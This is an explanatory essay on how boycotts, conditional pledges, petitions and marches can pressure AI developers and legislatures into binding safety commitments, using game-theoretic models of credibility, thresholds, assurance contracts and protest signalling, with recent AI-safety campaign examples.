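# Collective Threats as a Way to Win Binding Safety Commitments from Legislatures and AI Developers

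## What a collective threat is and what makes one believable

A collective threat is a statement by many people that they will jointly harm a target's interests unless it meets their demand. The target may be a legislature, government or company. Examples include a union announcing a strike date, customers saying they will close their accounts unless a bank changes its lending, and voters telling a legislator that they will back the challenger unless a bill passes. Much of the theory comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which the economist Thomas Schelling wrote mainly about nuclear deterrence but counted the strike and the boycott among his examples of bargaining by threat. Campaigners now also make such threats against AI companies and the legislatures that could regulate them.

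These campaigners usually want an AI safety commitment, which is a promise to do or not do certain things in order to limit the harm that a company's AI systems might cause. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of these commitments to the US government. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The full text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, has eight commitments, which the companies intended to keep in effect until regulation covered the same issues. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the text does not spell out how bad test results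 should affect the decision to release a model. Sixteen organisations went further on that point in May 2024, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Both sets are voluntary, and companies have kept such promises unevenly. A legislature can also impose the same duties by law.

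### Appeals, warnings and promises

An appeal asks for something but sets no penalty for refusing. An open letter urging a developer to publish its test results is an appeal, and it may succeed by changing what the managers believe or care about. The letter becomes a threat if the signatories add that they will cancel their subscriptions unless the developer publishes the results.

Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. In his strict usage, a person who threatens announces an act that he would rather not carry out, while a person who warns announces an act that he would have good reason to carry out anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, whereas telling him that you will call the police is a warning. The broad definition of a collective threat covers both, and a real campaign usually includes both sorts of people. Some customers already half prefer a rival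 product and will leave if the company disappoints them. Others depend on the product and would be worse off without it. It is much harder for this second group to explain why they would act against their own interest than for the first group to show what they prefer.

A promise differs from a threat in that it commits the speaker to something the other side welcomes. As Schelling observed, the maker of a promise has to carry it out if it works, whereas the maker of a threat has to carry it out only if it fails. Investors who offer a company new money in return for a safety policy must provide the money if the company accepts. Customers who threaten to leave have to give up the product only if the company refuses. In principle, then, a group with very little to offer can still bargain, provided that the target believes its threat.

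Some concessions would have come without any threat, and outsiders can have trouble telling which ones. The White House announced the 2023 commitments while it was drafting an executive order and planning to pursue legislation. A company might have signed out of conviction, to soften rules it saw coming, or because it already did most of what the text required. The announcement mentions no group of customers or workers prepared to penalize the companies, so it is poor evidence that collective threats work.

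### The target's calculation

Take a company whose managers care only about money. Let C be the cost of conceding, H the harm that the group would do by carrying out its threat, and p the probability, in the managers' judgement, that the group will carry it out if they refuse. They should concede when

C < p × H.

Suppose a safety commitment would cost a company $30 million and a boycott would cost it $200 million. Refusing has the lower expected cost only if the managers put the chance of a boycott below 15%. If they put it at 10%, the expected loss from refusing is $20 million, so they refuse. If a well-attended meeting or a published list of names raises their estimate to 20%, the expected loss becomes $40 million and they should agree.

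Schelling's condition gives the same threshold. In his model, the target gets 0 by complying, gains 1 by defying an empty threat, and loses X by defying one that is carried out. Complying is better on average once the probability of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X). Defying an empty threat saves the company $30 million, while defying a real one leaves it $170 million worse off than conceding. X is therefore 170/30, which puts the threshold at 15%.

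So the organisers do not have to persuade anyone that a boycott is likely. Managers who think there is an 80% chance that nothing will happen may still be better off giving in. On this simple view, a one-in-five chance that every customer leaves is as bad as a near certainty that a fifth of them do, since the expected loss is $40 million either way. Inflating the threat can reduce the expected loss. If the organisers talk of $400 million in damage and the managers' estimate of the probability drops to 5%, the expected loss falls to $20 million. Schelling thought that a threat could be too large only if its size made it hard to believe.

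The rule leaves a good deal out. Managers may fear that yielding once will invite further demands, in which case C is larger than the loss from the commitment itself. Some people resist out of stubbornness, as Schelling noted. And a legislator counts lost votes or a lost seat where a company counts dollars, which makes the calculation much rougher. The rule is still useful because it separates the things a campaign can try to change: the loss from agreeing, the damage from refusing, and the odds.

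### The threatener's side

The odds are the difficult part, because carrying out a threat hurts the people who made it. Say the $200 million comes from a million customers who each pay $200 a year, and that leaving would take time and trouble worth $40 to each of them, or $40 million for the group. The threat may look worthwhile before the company answers. But after a refusal, the customers would be losing the equivalent of $40 million over a concession that the company has already denied them. The managers can work this out too, and they will doubt the threat unless something has changed the calculation.

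Whether the threat works depends on whether the customers would carry it out, not on the company losing five times as much as they would. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, two game theorists of the 1950s, held that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener, but Schelling disagreed. For example, a driver can threaten to crash his new car into someone's old one, even though he would lose more. If the other driver believes him, he gets his way without any damage to his car.

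Carrying out the threat may be worthwhile for the customers even after the company refuses. They may be disgusted enough to want to leave anyway, or expect that a few months of lost revenue will change the company's mind. They may also want to be believed next time, although this only helps if the same people, or at least the same organisation, will make another demand.

Otherwise they must bind themselves in advance. Schelling described several ways to do so. A group can stake its reputation on acting, so that backing down becomes humiliating. It can sign a contract with a third party that makes retreat expensive, or hand the decision to an agent whose salary or standing depends on carrying out the threat. It can also divide one large threat into a series of small ones. Few managers will believe that staff would walk out for a year, but a one-day stoppage is plausible, and once it has happened,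 a two-day stoppage becomes more plausible.

Vague terms make a threat much less believable. If the demand is for "adequate safety testing", then when the time comes to carry out the threat, both sides will look for a reading under which the company has already complied, because carrying it out would hurt them both. Schelling therefore advised tying a threat to visible acts and leaving little room for judgement. A demand that the target change its conduct also needs a deadline. *Credible Commitments*, a teaching text on bargaining between states, illustrates this with Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, who said during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that he was ready to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. This was bad strategy, since the Soviets could have used the time to make their missiles operational. A developer in the middle of training a model could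 similarly stall until after the release date.

A group that has bound itself should still consider whether to make the threat, because even a sound threat can fail if the message doesn't get through or the organisers have misjudged what the target cares about. If the commitment is worth $60 million to the customers and a boycott would cost them $40 million, threatening pays as long as the chance of failure is below 60%. This calculation pools the gains and losses of a million people, but each of them would prefer to let the others boycott.

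Schelling also describes a robber who holds up twenty men with a gun and six bullets. They could overpower him if they were willing to lose six men, and they could disarm him without losing anyone if he believed they were willing. But he can stop them from agreeing on a plan by threatening to shoot any two who talk to each other. He can also keep them all from moving by announcing that he will shoot whoever moves first. An employer who dismisses the first organiser uses much the same tactic.

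### Why a threat needs an assurance

The twenty men must also make a believable promise to spare the robber if he drops the gun. If he expects them to kill him anyway, he has no reason to drop it. A promise not to carry out a threat if the target complies is called an assurance, and without one a threat gives the target no reason to comply.

The decision rule shows this directly. Let q be the probability that the group will do the harm even if the target concedes. Conceding now costs C plus q × H, and the target should concede only when

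C < (p − q) × H.

At p = 20%, the company was ready to agree. But if its managers also see a 10% chance (q) that the boycott will go ahead even if they agree, conceding costs $30 million and reduces the expected harm by only $20 million, so they refuse. To win agreement, the organisers have to bring q below 5%. Louder protest may not help, because anger that makes a boycott seem more likely after a refusal can also make it seem more likely after an agreement.

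Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, found this tension in relations between states. They argued that a target must estimate both whether the challenger will act if the target resists and whether the challenger will stop if the target complies. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a confrontation with China, and randomly varied how powerful China was and how it had behaved in the past. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, while a record of restraint made its assurances more credible. The participants were members of the public imagining a foreign government, so the results apply to managers facing a boycott only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable.

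A crowd may well find it harder than a state does to assure its target that giving in will end the action. A state has a government that can call off its forces, but when a company settles with one campaign group, another may continue the boycott or return with more demands. The target therefore benefits from dealing with an organisation that can end the action as well as start it, and from a demand with a clear end. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, wrote that the victim has to know what is wanted and may need assurance about what is not wanted.

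### What people can withhold, and what they may threaten

Customers can stop buying, and workers can stop working. Even a small strike can do great damage if the strikers are hard to replace, though they give up their wages to do it. Voters can withhold their votes, but because the ballot is secret, none of them can prove afterwards that they carried out the threat. Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank, and this can happen very fast because each has a reason to withdraw before the cash runs out. Citizens can also stop keeping the peace, which a government depends on most of them to do most of the time.

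Public order doesn't quite fit in that list, for a reason that bears on whether a threat is legitimate. A customer who refuses to buy takes away nothing the company had a right to keep, because she owes it no further purchases. Someone who carried out a threat to burn down its data centre or attack its staff would take away something it did have a right to keep. Philosophers of coercion often express this as a question about the baseline. They ask whether the target ends up worse off than it was entitled to be, or only worse off than it hoped to be.

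People may usually threaten to do whatever they may rightly do, but blackmail is a well-known exception. I may be free to publish your secret and still wrong you by demanding money to keep quiet. Withholding business can also be wrong, as when people boycott a shop because of its owner's race. Linda Radzik's *Boycotts and the Social Enforcement of Justice* (2017) argues that a just complaint does not settle whether a boycott is justified, because boycotters may be doing different things: avoiding complicity, protesting, punishing, or coercing. A boycott meant to force a company to sign a safety commitment is coercive, and its organisers need to defend it as such.

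When a threat involves public order, its legitimacy depends largely on what the speaker threatens. People may threaten to march or to stop cooperating with officials, but they have no right to threaten a riot. A leader who says with regret that he cannot guarantee the crowd's behavior if the government refuses falls between these cases. His statement sounds like a warning but can work as a threat that leaves something to chance.

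Lawful threats also have a practical advantage over violent ones. People who plan a lawful boycott can collect signatures, publish a deadline and appoint a committee with the power to call it off. These steps make it easier to believe both the threat and the assurance that it will be dropped if the target concedes. People who plan violence have to hide most of their preparations, and their target can call the police instead of conceding.

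### How firm a concession is

A concession is anything the target gives in response to the threat, and some concessions are much easier to take back than others. A statement is the easiest, because a chief executive who says that safety comes first can say something else next year and suffer only some embarrassment. A company policy is firmer, because staff build procedures around it and outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the text, but the people who wrote it can usually rewrite it. The Seoul commitments are about as firm as a company policy, since they allow the signatories' approaches to change (they "may evolve") as long as the signatories explain the changes publicly.

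A concession counts as a binding commitment when withdrawing it would harm the target or be unlawful. A contract can bind a company because the other party can sue if the company breaks it. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or make deals, because its promises would be worth little. A union agreement with a clause on safety testing binds the company in this way until the agreement expires. A law is usually the hardest concession to withdraw, because the company cannot cancel it and the legislature needs a new majority to repeal it. The legislature can also weaken the law by amending it or cutting the enforcer's budget. This ranking is rough, since a contract with heavy damages may bind a company more tightly than a statute with a trivial fine.

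Firmer concessions also tend to cost the target more, so a threat may win only a weak one. In the example, a 10% chance of a boycott gives the managers an expected loss of $20 million. They would refuse the $30 million commitment, but would gladly spend $1 million on a statement and an advisory panel if that were enough to avert the boycott. Organisers who want a contract or a law have to ask for it specifically and agree among themselves beforehand that they won't call off the boycott in return for a statement.

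## How scattered people agree to act together

In the boycott example above, a million customers each pay $200 a year, would lose $40 worth of time and trouble by leaving, and value the safety commitment at $60. If they all left together, they might well get it. But one customer who cancels removes only a millionth of the revenue at stake, which is far too little to raise the chance of a concession by the 67 percentage points needed to justify her $40 loss. If she stays and the others succeed without her, she still gets the commitment, since a safer AI system also protects the people who kept their subscriptions. Economists would call her a free rider, and they would call the commitment a public good because it benefits people whether or not they helped win it.

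People may fail to act together because they free ride or because they expect others not to act. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates both problems with a town that must build a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike while everyone else stays at home wastes effort worth 100. If the others do build it, she gains 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. She does better at home in both cases, but she is free riding only if the others work. If they don't, she stays at home because an unfinished dike is useless. Tabarrok then imagined a town where everyone refuses to free ride but nobody knows that the others feel the same way. If each resident expects the rest to stay at home, the town floods. Customers who would gladly join others in leaving a company may stay for the same reason, and a campaign can win them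 over just by showing them that others would leave too.

### Thresholds

People differ in how many others must join a collective action before they will. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) built a model on that difference in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's participation threshold is the number of others at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for her, so it depends on what she has to lose as well as on what she believes. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

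Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so no one joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

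The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the movement stops growing when it reaches a level at which F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. While they clustered fairly closely around the average, no more than about six people joined. Once their standard deviation, a measure of spread, passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. The average had not moved, but the wider spread had supplied enough people with very low thresholds to get things going.

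The same level of discontent can therefore produce a mass movement or nothing. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the extreme case of a group where everyone would act as soon as one other person did. These people are much more willing to act than Granovetter's crowd, but none of them will go first. A manager who concludes from years of quiet that customers are content may be badly wrong, and so may an organiser who expects a boycott to spread because survey answers are angry.

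A single missing person probably matters less in a real crowd than among the 100 people in the square. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes joined a little too early or too late, and the outcome then depended much less on any one person. Occasionally somebody acted on a whim and set off a group in which nobody would otherwise have gone first. These effects were stronger in larger groups, so among a million customers somebody will probably make up for a small gap in the thresholds. Neither Granovetter's paper nor the simulations tested the models empirically, however. The models explain how discontent can fail to become action, but an organiser can't use them to predict a boycott without knowing people's thresholds, which people may not know themselves.

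### Knowing what others know

In the simplest version of the model, everyone can see how many people have joined. Customers at home can't, and they may care more about some people than others. Granovetter gave the example of a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has. He sees 48 rioters among 100 people and holds back. But if he gives his friends double weight, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, he perceives the share as 52.5% and joins. This is one reason to organise through workplaces and clubs, where people know each other.

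People may fail to act together even when all of them are willing and they know a good deal about each other. The political scientist Michael Chwe showed why with a group of four, all willing to act, but only if at least two others do. Ann is friends with Ben and Dan, who are both friends with Carol, and each person knows only whether his or her own friends are willing. Ann knows that she, Ben and Dan are willing, which would be enough. But she can't tell whether Ben knows of two other willing people, because his other friend is Carol, and Ann doesn't know whether Carol is willing. If Carol were unwilling, Ben would know only that Ann was willing, and he wouldn't act. So Ann can't rely on him, and the others reason in the same way. If the group had the same number of friendships, but three of the four were all friends with one another, those three would act.

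The first group lacked common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe used the idea to explain public ceremonies and the high price of Super Bowl ads, since each viewer knows that millions of others are watching. A private email telling each customer that most of the others are ready to leave would inform them all without creating common knowledge, because nobody could tell who else had read it. A show of hands at a meeting does create it, and so does a running total on a public web page, though less reliably. To prevent common knowledge, Schelling's robber with six bullets threatened to shoot any two men who talked.

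### The conditional pledge

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if enough other people make the same promise. In Tabarrok's town, the mayor calls the residents to the town hall and announces that work will begin only if enough of them turn up to finish the dike. A resident who turns up with too few others now loses nothing instead of 100. But staying home while the others build still brings 950, compared with 900 for helping, so a selfish resident will stay home. The mayor can deal with that too by announcing that work will begin only if everyone agrees, so that each resident chooses between getting 900 and a flood.

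Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved a similar result for money. Residents contribute whatever they like towards a streetlight, and a collector buys it if the total covers the cost and otherwise returns the contributions. The residents get the light whenever it is worth more to them together than it costs. The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman admitted is a very strong assumption. Their definition of equilibrium also rules out the outcome in which nobody gives because nobody expects anyone else to. Tabarrok pointed out that this outcome returns if signing takes even a little trouble, such as a walk to the town hall, because residents who expect the others to stay away won't bother to go. He added that any failure of common knowledge can break the agreement.

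Tabarrok's remedy was to pay the signers a bonus if the pledge fails. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), he gives the example of someone who is asked for $80 towards a good worth $100 to her. If the others sign and the scheme needs her too, she gains $20 by signing. If too few others sign, she collects the bonus. When the scheme needs every signature, she should therefore sign no matter what she expects the others to do. When it needs only some of them, she may still stay out and save $80 if she expects enough others to sign, but if she expects too few, she will sign to get the bonus. The scheme therefore no longer fails just because people expect it to. It can still fail when people don't reveal how much they value the good. In one version of Tabarrok's model, where valuations are spread evenly and a provider sets the terms to maximize profit, it succeeds only about half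 the time. Tabarrok has since tested refund bonuses with the economists Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, and in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) he reported that they work in laboratory experiments.

These contracts collect money, which can be held until the number of contributors is known, whereas people who sign a boycott pledge usually give only a promise. Still, a pledge signed by a few people can start a much larger action. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2 could agree to act if all three signed. Each would then be acting with two others, and the three together would bring in the person with threshold 3, followed by everyone else.

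### A pledge with numbers

Suppose organisers want the company in the boycott example to accept the $30 million safety commitment. They open a pledge to paying customers for 90 days, with a trigger of 200,000 signatures. Each signer promises to cancel on 1 June if the pledge has reached the trigger by the deadline and the company still hasn't agreed. If the pledge falls short, the promises lapse. If it reaches 200,000, the organisers take the list to the company. The cancellations would cost $40 million a year, so managers who believe the signers will follow through should accept the commitment. No customer then has to cancel, whereas the residents still have to dig when their pledge succeeds.

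A customer might think there is a 70% chance that the company will give in once the pledge has enough signatures to trigger it. If her signature were the one that triggered it, signing would be worth 0.7 × $60 − 0.3 × $40, or $30. But her signature almost certainly won't be the deciding one. If the pledge reaches the trigger without her, signing only adds a 30% chance of losing $40, an expected loss of $12. So the pledge protects her from leaving alone, but a purely selfish customer would still let the others sign. The organisers need people who will do their share once they know that others will. They could copy the mayor and require all million customers to sign, but then a single refusal would end the campaign.

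Even a pledge that reaches its trigger can fail if a small share of the names are invalid or a few signers back out. If a fifth of the 200,000 names are duplicates, jokes or people who never had a subscription, 160,000 customers remain. If one in ten of those changes their mind, 144,000 cancel, the company loses $28.8 million, and it was right to refuse. The organisers can check names against receipts. It is harder to make people follow through, because after a refusal each of them faces $40 of trouble for little benefit. A $50 deposit, which a third party returns on proof of cancellation, would make leaving the cheaper choice, but many people who would give an email address won't give $50. A refund bonus without a deposit could make matters worse by attracting people who want the bonus but don't intend to leave.

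The organisers could allow for these losses by setting a higher trigger. But if they ask for 500,000 signatures and get 180,000, they release everyone from the pledge, even though 180,000 cancellations would have cost the company $36 million. A very low count does more damage, because the managers can see it too. If the managers had put the chance of a full boycott at 10% and only 9,000 people sign, they might lower it to 2%, which cuts their expected loss from $20 million to $4 million. The organisers could hide the count until it reaches the trigger, but they would lose the common knowledge that draws in hesitant people. Or they could drop the deadline so that the pledge never officially fails, but then the managers will wonder how many people still mean what they signed two years ago.

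### A boycott petition with several ways out

In 2024, two years before the ChatGPT boycott, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, proposed a petition committing subscribers to boycott OpenAI. The contributor argued that individuals paying $20 a month supplied most of the company's revenue, and that they would lose little by leaving because OpenAI offered a free version and a rival's product was at least as good. The petition's main demand came from the Right to Warn letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to raise safety concerns about their employers.

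Unusually, each signer would choose what OpenAI had to do to end her own boycott. A single petition could therefore include people who might find part of the letter too demanding, as well as people who might think OpenAI would still be dangerous after accepting all of it and so wouldn't want to start paying again. The proposal gave no trigger number, and its author was still looking for somewhere to host the petition.

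A made-up example shows the drawback of this flexibility. Suppose 100,000 subscribers, who together pay OpenAI $24 million a year, sign. Half will come back if OpenAI frees former staff to criticise it, which would cost the company $5 million. Another 30,000 also want outside safety testing, which would cost a further $6 million. The last 20,000 want both of these and a limit on training, which would cost a further $10 million.

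| What OpenAI grants | Cost | Subscribers who return | Revenue recovered | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to criticise | $5m | 50,000 | $12.0m | $7.0m |
| The above and outside testing | $11m | 80,000 | $19.2m | $8.2m |
| All three demands | $21m | 100,000 | $24.0m | $3.0m |

OpenAI does best by granting two demands and losing the last 20,000 subscribers. If all 100,000 had held out for the limit on training, OpenAI would have done better to grant everything than to refuse. The strictest signers therefore lose leverage when the others settle for less. But they might have had no leverage alone, because losing them would cost OpenAI $4.8 million, which is less than the cost of granting even the cheapest demand.

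The company can make this calculation only if it knows how many signers chose each condition. If the organisers publish just the total, the managers can't tell whether the first concession would bring back 50,000 people or 5,000. They would have to guess the chance that the harm will continue after a concession (q in the earlier rule), and a cautious manager will guess high. Letting signers write their own conditions would make the assurance even less clear, since nobody can say when OpenAI has begun to "take safety seriously". This kind of petition would work better with a short list of specific conditions, a public tally for each, and someone with the authority to announce that OpenAI has met one.

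### The march that needs 100,000 people

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organisers ask readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. They will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they think a small march can send the wrong message. They aim to give at least a month's notice, barring an emergency. They have set no deadline for reaching 100,000, but will put their efforts into other strategies if they never do. The pledge works in the same way as one for a collective threat, although the march itself is an appeal.

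The pledge has grown slowly, from 711 sign-ups in about February 2026, when the page's designer published *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* on LessWrong, to 1,056 by the end of May. Another 1,896 people had asked only to be notified. If sign-ups continued at that pace, the pledge would take about eighty years to reach its trigger. The designer hoped that passing 1,000 would make the march look possible and speed up sign-ups, but this had not happened by the end of May.

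The target is also much larger than the crowds AI protests have drawn. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported about 300 people at the peak of a London march in February 2026. Nearly 200 gathered in San Francisco in March, and an organiser quoted in Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put turnout at a later London march in the hundreds.

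One reader of the LessWrong post suggested a first march of 10,000, which might encourage more people to join the next. The designer replied that a march that size would take about as much work as one of 100,000 and would use up hard-won favours from famous people. Another reader was willing to fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. A lower trigger is easier to reach but loses people who would join only a larger march, and nobody has measured how many of them there are. Given the count in May, the case for starting smaller looks fairly strong.

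The pledges are also loose commitments. MIRI tells supporters that the trigger means "you can be sure your presence will count", which is true only if the others turn up. One early supporter entered the same name and email address twice, without knowing whether the site would count both. Another reader objected that, even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all possible dates would be feasible. The designer expected most ordinary signers to mean only that they would make a good-faith effort to come. Loose pledges matter less for the march than for the boycott, where losing fairly few participants made refusal the better choice for the company. If half of 100,000 signers came, 50,000 people would still march in Washington.

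Protesters can also demand a conditional pledge. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes joining a San Francisco march in July because it demanded that the head of every major AI developer publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major developer in the world credibly does the same. Employees could similarly make a strike conditional on walkouts at rival companies. The condition makes the protesters' demand easier to accept, because no company would have to stop while its rivals carried on. But it has the same weakness as the mayor's rule that everyone must agree. One developer's refusal releases all the others, and a chief executive who expects such a refusal can make the promise with little expectation of having to pause.

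## What petitions and marches tell the people they are aimed at

A march stops traffic for an afternoon but does a legislature hardly any harm, and a petition does even less. If either one sways a legislator who cares only about keeping her seat, it is because she has learned something about what people may do later, such as vote for her challenger. In the decision rule from the first section, a petition or march changes p, the target's estimate of the chance that refusing will bring harm. It can raise p even if the organisers threaten nothing, and it can lower p if fewer people take part than the target feared.

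### How a target reads a crowd

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) gives the standard model of how leaders learn from protests. In the model, a political leader sees how many people protest but not why each of them came. Extremists protest regardless of what they know about the policy, to push the leader towards their side. Many moderates stay at home because they are nearly indifferent and protesting takes effort. The remaining moderates protest only if what they know gives them a reason to, so the leader can learn only from their turnout. She subtracts the number of extremists she expects and changes the policy if enough protesters remain.

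Suppose a senator expects 3,000 activists at any march against AI companies, and would change her vote if at least 1,500 other people joined them. A crowd of 5,000 would persuade her, but if she knew the organisers had 7,000 regulars who came to everything, a crowd of 8,000 would not. The organisers can surprise her once by getting more of their regulars to come, but she will expect that many next time. A few hundred unexpected people could influence her more than a larger turnout of regulars.

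Lohmann's leader wants to know which policy is better. A senator who is worried about re-election wants to know whether voters will punish her, and she can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that voters will punish her for failing to pass an AI safety law. Then a large online petition appears. She reckons that such a petition would appear with probability 0.9 if voters were going to punish her and 0.6 if they weren't, since plenty of people will sign something that takes ten seconds. Her new estimate is

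(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%.

Suppose tens of thousands of people take a day off work to queue outside their legislators' offices instead of signing a petition. One legislator thinks the probability of this is 0.5 if voters are going to punish her and only 0.05 if they aren't. Her estimate of the probability that they will punish her rises from 10% to 0.05 / 0.095, or about 53%.

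| Event | Probability if voters will punish her | Probability if they won't | Her estimate if it happens | Her estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online petition | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| Mass action | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% | 6% |

The mass action is less likely than the petition whether or not voters are serious, but it is ten times as likely if they are serious as if they are not, while the petition is only one and a half times as likely. Economists call an act like the mass action a costly signal, because people who cared little would not go to the trouble. If conceding becomes worthwhile at 15%, as it did for the company in the boycott example, the senator should refuse after the petition and agree after the mass action. Seeing both would raise her estimate to 62.5% if they were independent evidence, but the same people probably signed and queued, so the true figure is lower.

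The last column shows why campaigns keep launching petitions that persuade nobody. Once legislators expect a petition on every issue, the absence of one suggests that hardly anyone cares. Even a very large petition can fail. In 1839, Britain's Parliament rejected a Chartist petition with more than a million signatures. Organisers can put more pressure on legislators by making a petition harder to sign. A senator may worry more about 5,000 people who have proved that they live in her state and voted in the last election than about 500,000 email addresses.

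### When a large crowd is uninformative

*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) proves that a protest may convey nothing to its target, however many citizens there are, if each citizen has only weak evidence about which policy is better.

The argument depends on when a single protester changes the outcome. Suppose a government will restrict a new AI model only if it is at least 90% sure that the model is dangerous, while citizens would restrict it at 50%. The government would reach 90% once 10,000 people protested. For a citizen whose own evidence mildly suggests that the model is safe, joining matters only if exactly 9,999 others protest. In that case the chance of danger is already close to 90%, and her weak evidence lowers it only to about 85%, so she still wants the restriction and joins. She would stay at home only if her evidence were strong enough to bring the chance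 below 50%. Others with similarly weak evidence reason the same way, so people protest whichever way their evidence points, and the government, which can work this out, ignores them.

Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini explained in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (2020) that the trouble arises because the government cannot commit itself to a rule. If it had to change the policy at a fixed turnout, the protest would work like an election, which generally does combine what voters know. They also tested the theory in a laboratory and online, with participants playing citizens and policy makers. When the two sides' interests differed more, protests became less informative and policy makers paid less attention to them, although the citizens were more honest than the theory predicted. Protests became more informative when citizens could share their evidence in groups before deciding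 whether to protest. A group's pooled evidence can be strong enough to keep its members at home, so their turnout is more informative when they do come. This suggests that a target should learn more from a professional body whose members have argued about the question than from the same number of strangers.

These models concern evidence about whether a policy is good, but a threat has a similar weakness. People who want a safety law have a strong incentive to exaggerate how likely they are to vote against a legislator if it doesn't pass. If exaggerating has no consequences for them, the legislator should expect all of them to do it.

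*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2019) adds two realistic features to Battaglini's model. Protesting is a burden for some people and enjoyable for others, and an unknown number of activists turn up regardless. People who enjoy marching always come, and people who find it very burdensome never do. The rest come only if their evidence favours the change, and the target learns from them. A protest can therefore convey information even when the target's interests are far from the citizens', which it could not do if protesting were no burden to anyone. But if the number of activists is too uncertain, the target ignores turnout, informed people see no point in coming, and the protest can suddenly stop conveying anything. Politicians who dislike a protest can exploit this. Donald Trump claimed that people protesting against the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh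 had been paid, and anyone who believed this had no reason to care how many there were.

### Rain on the Tea Party

Large protests tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so favourable votes afterwards don't prove that the protests worked. *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to separate the effect of protests from that of existing support. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for US tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement. Rain fell on some of the rallies and cut their attendance roughly in half. Among places with a similar chance of rain at that time of year, where it rained was largely luck.

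The places that stayed dry moved further to the right than those where it rained, and their rallies a year later were about twice as large. In the 2010 congressional elections, each additional 0.1% of the population at the 2009 rallies raised the Republican share of the vote by an estimated 1.9 percentage points. Members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively than those from rainy districts, scoring about 2 points higher in 2009 and 4 points higher in 2010 on the American Conservative Union's 100-point scale. Democrats from dry districts were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire.

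Signalling alone can't easily explain this. A representative who knows that it rained can allow for the weather, so she should learn as much from a small crowd on a wet day as from a large one on a dry day. Even if she heard only about rallies big enough to make the newspapers, she would have learned what her voters thought in other ways over the following months, and the gap between wet and dry districts should have narrowed. If anything, it widened. Madestam and colleagues concluded that the rallies had changed people's views as well as revealing them. Strangers met there, set up local groups and went on to persuade their neighbours. A legislator looking at a large march therefore has reason to worry about both the anger that already exists and the organisation that the marchers may build.

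The evidence is stronger for the effect on attendance than for the effect on the Republican vote share. Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis using rain on 627 April days from earlier years, before the Tea Party rallies. Rain on only 1% of those days appeared to affect attendance as much as rain on the actual rally day, but rain on 9% of them appeared to affect the Republican vote share as much, in either direction. The Tea Party also had a major party ready to take up its cause and an election a year and a half away, so a movement that neither major party has adopted would probably gain less from good weather.

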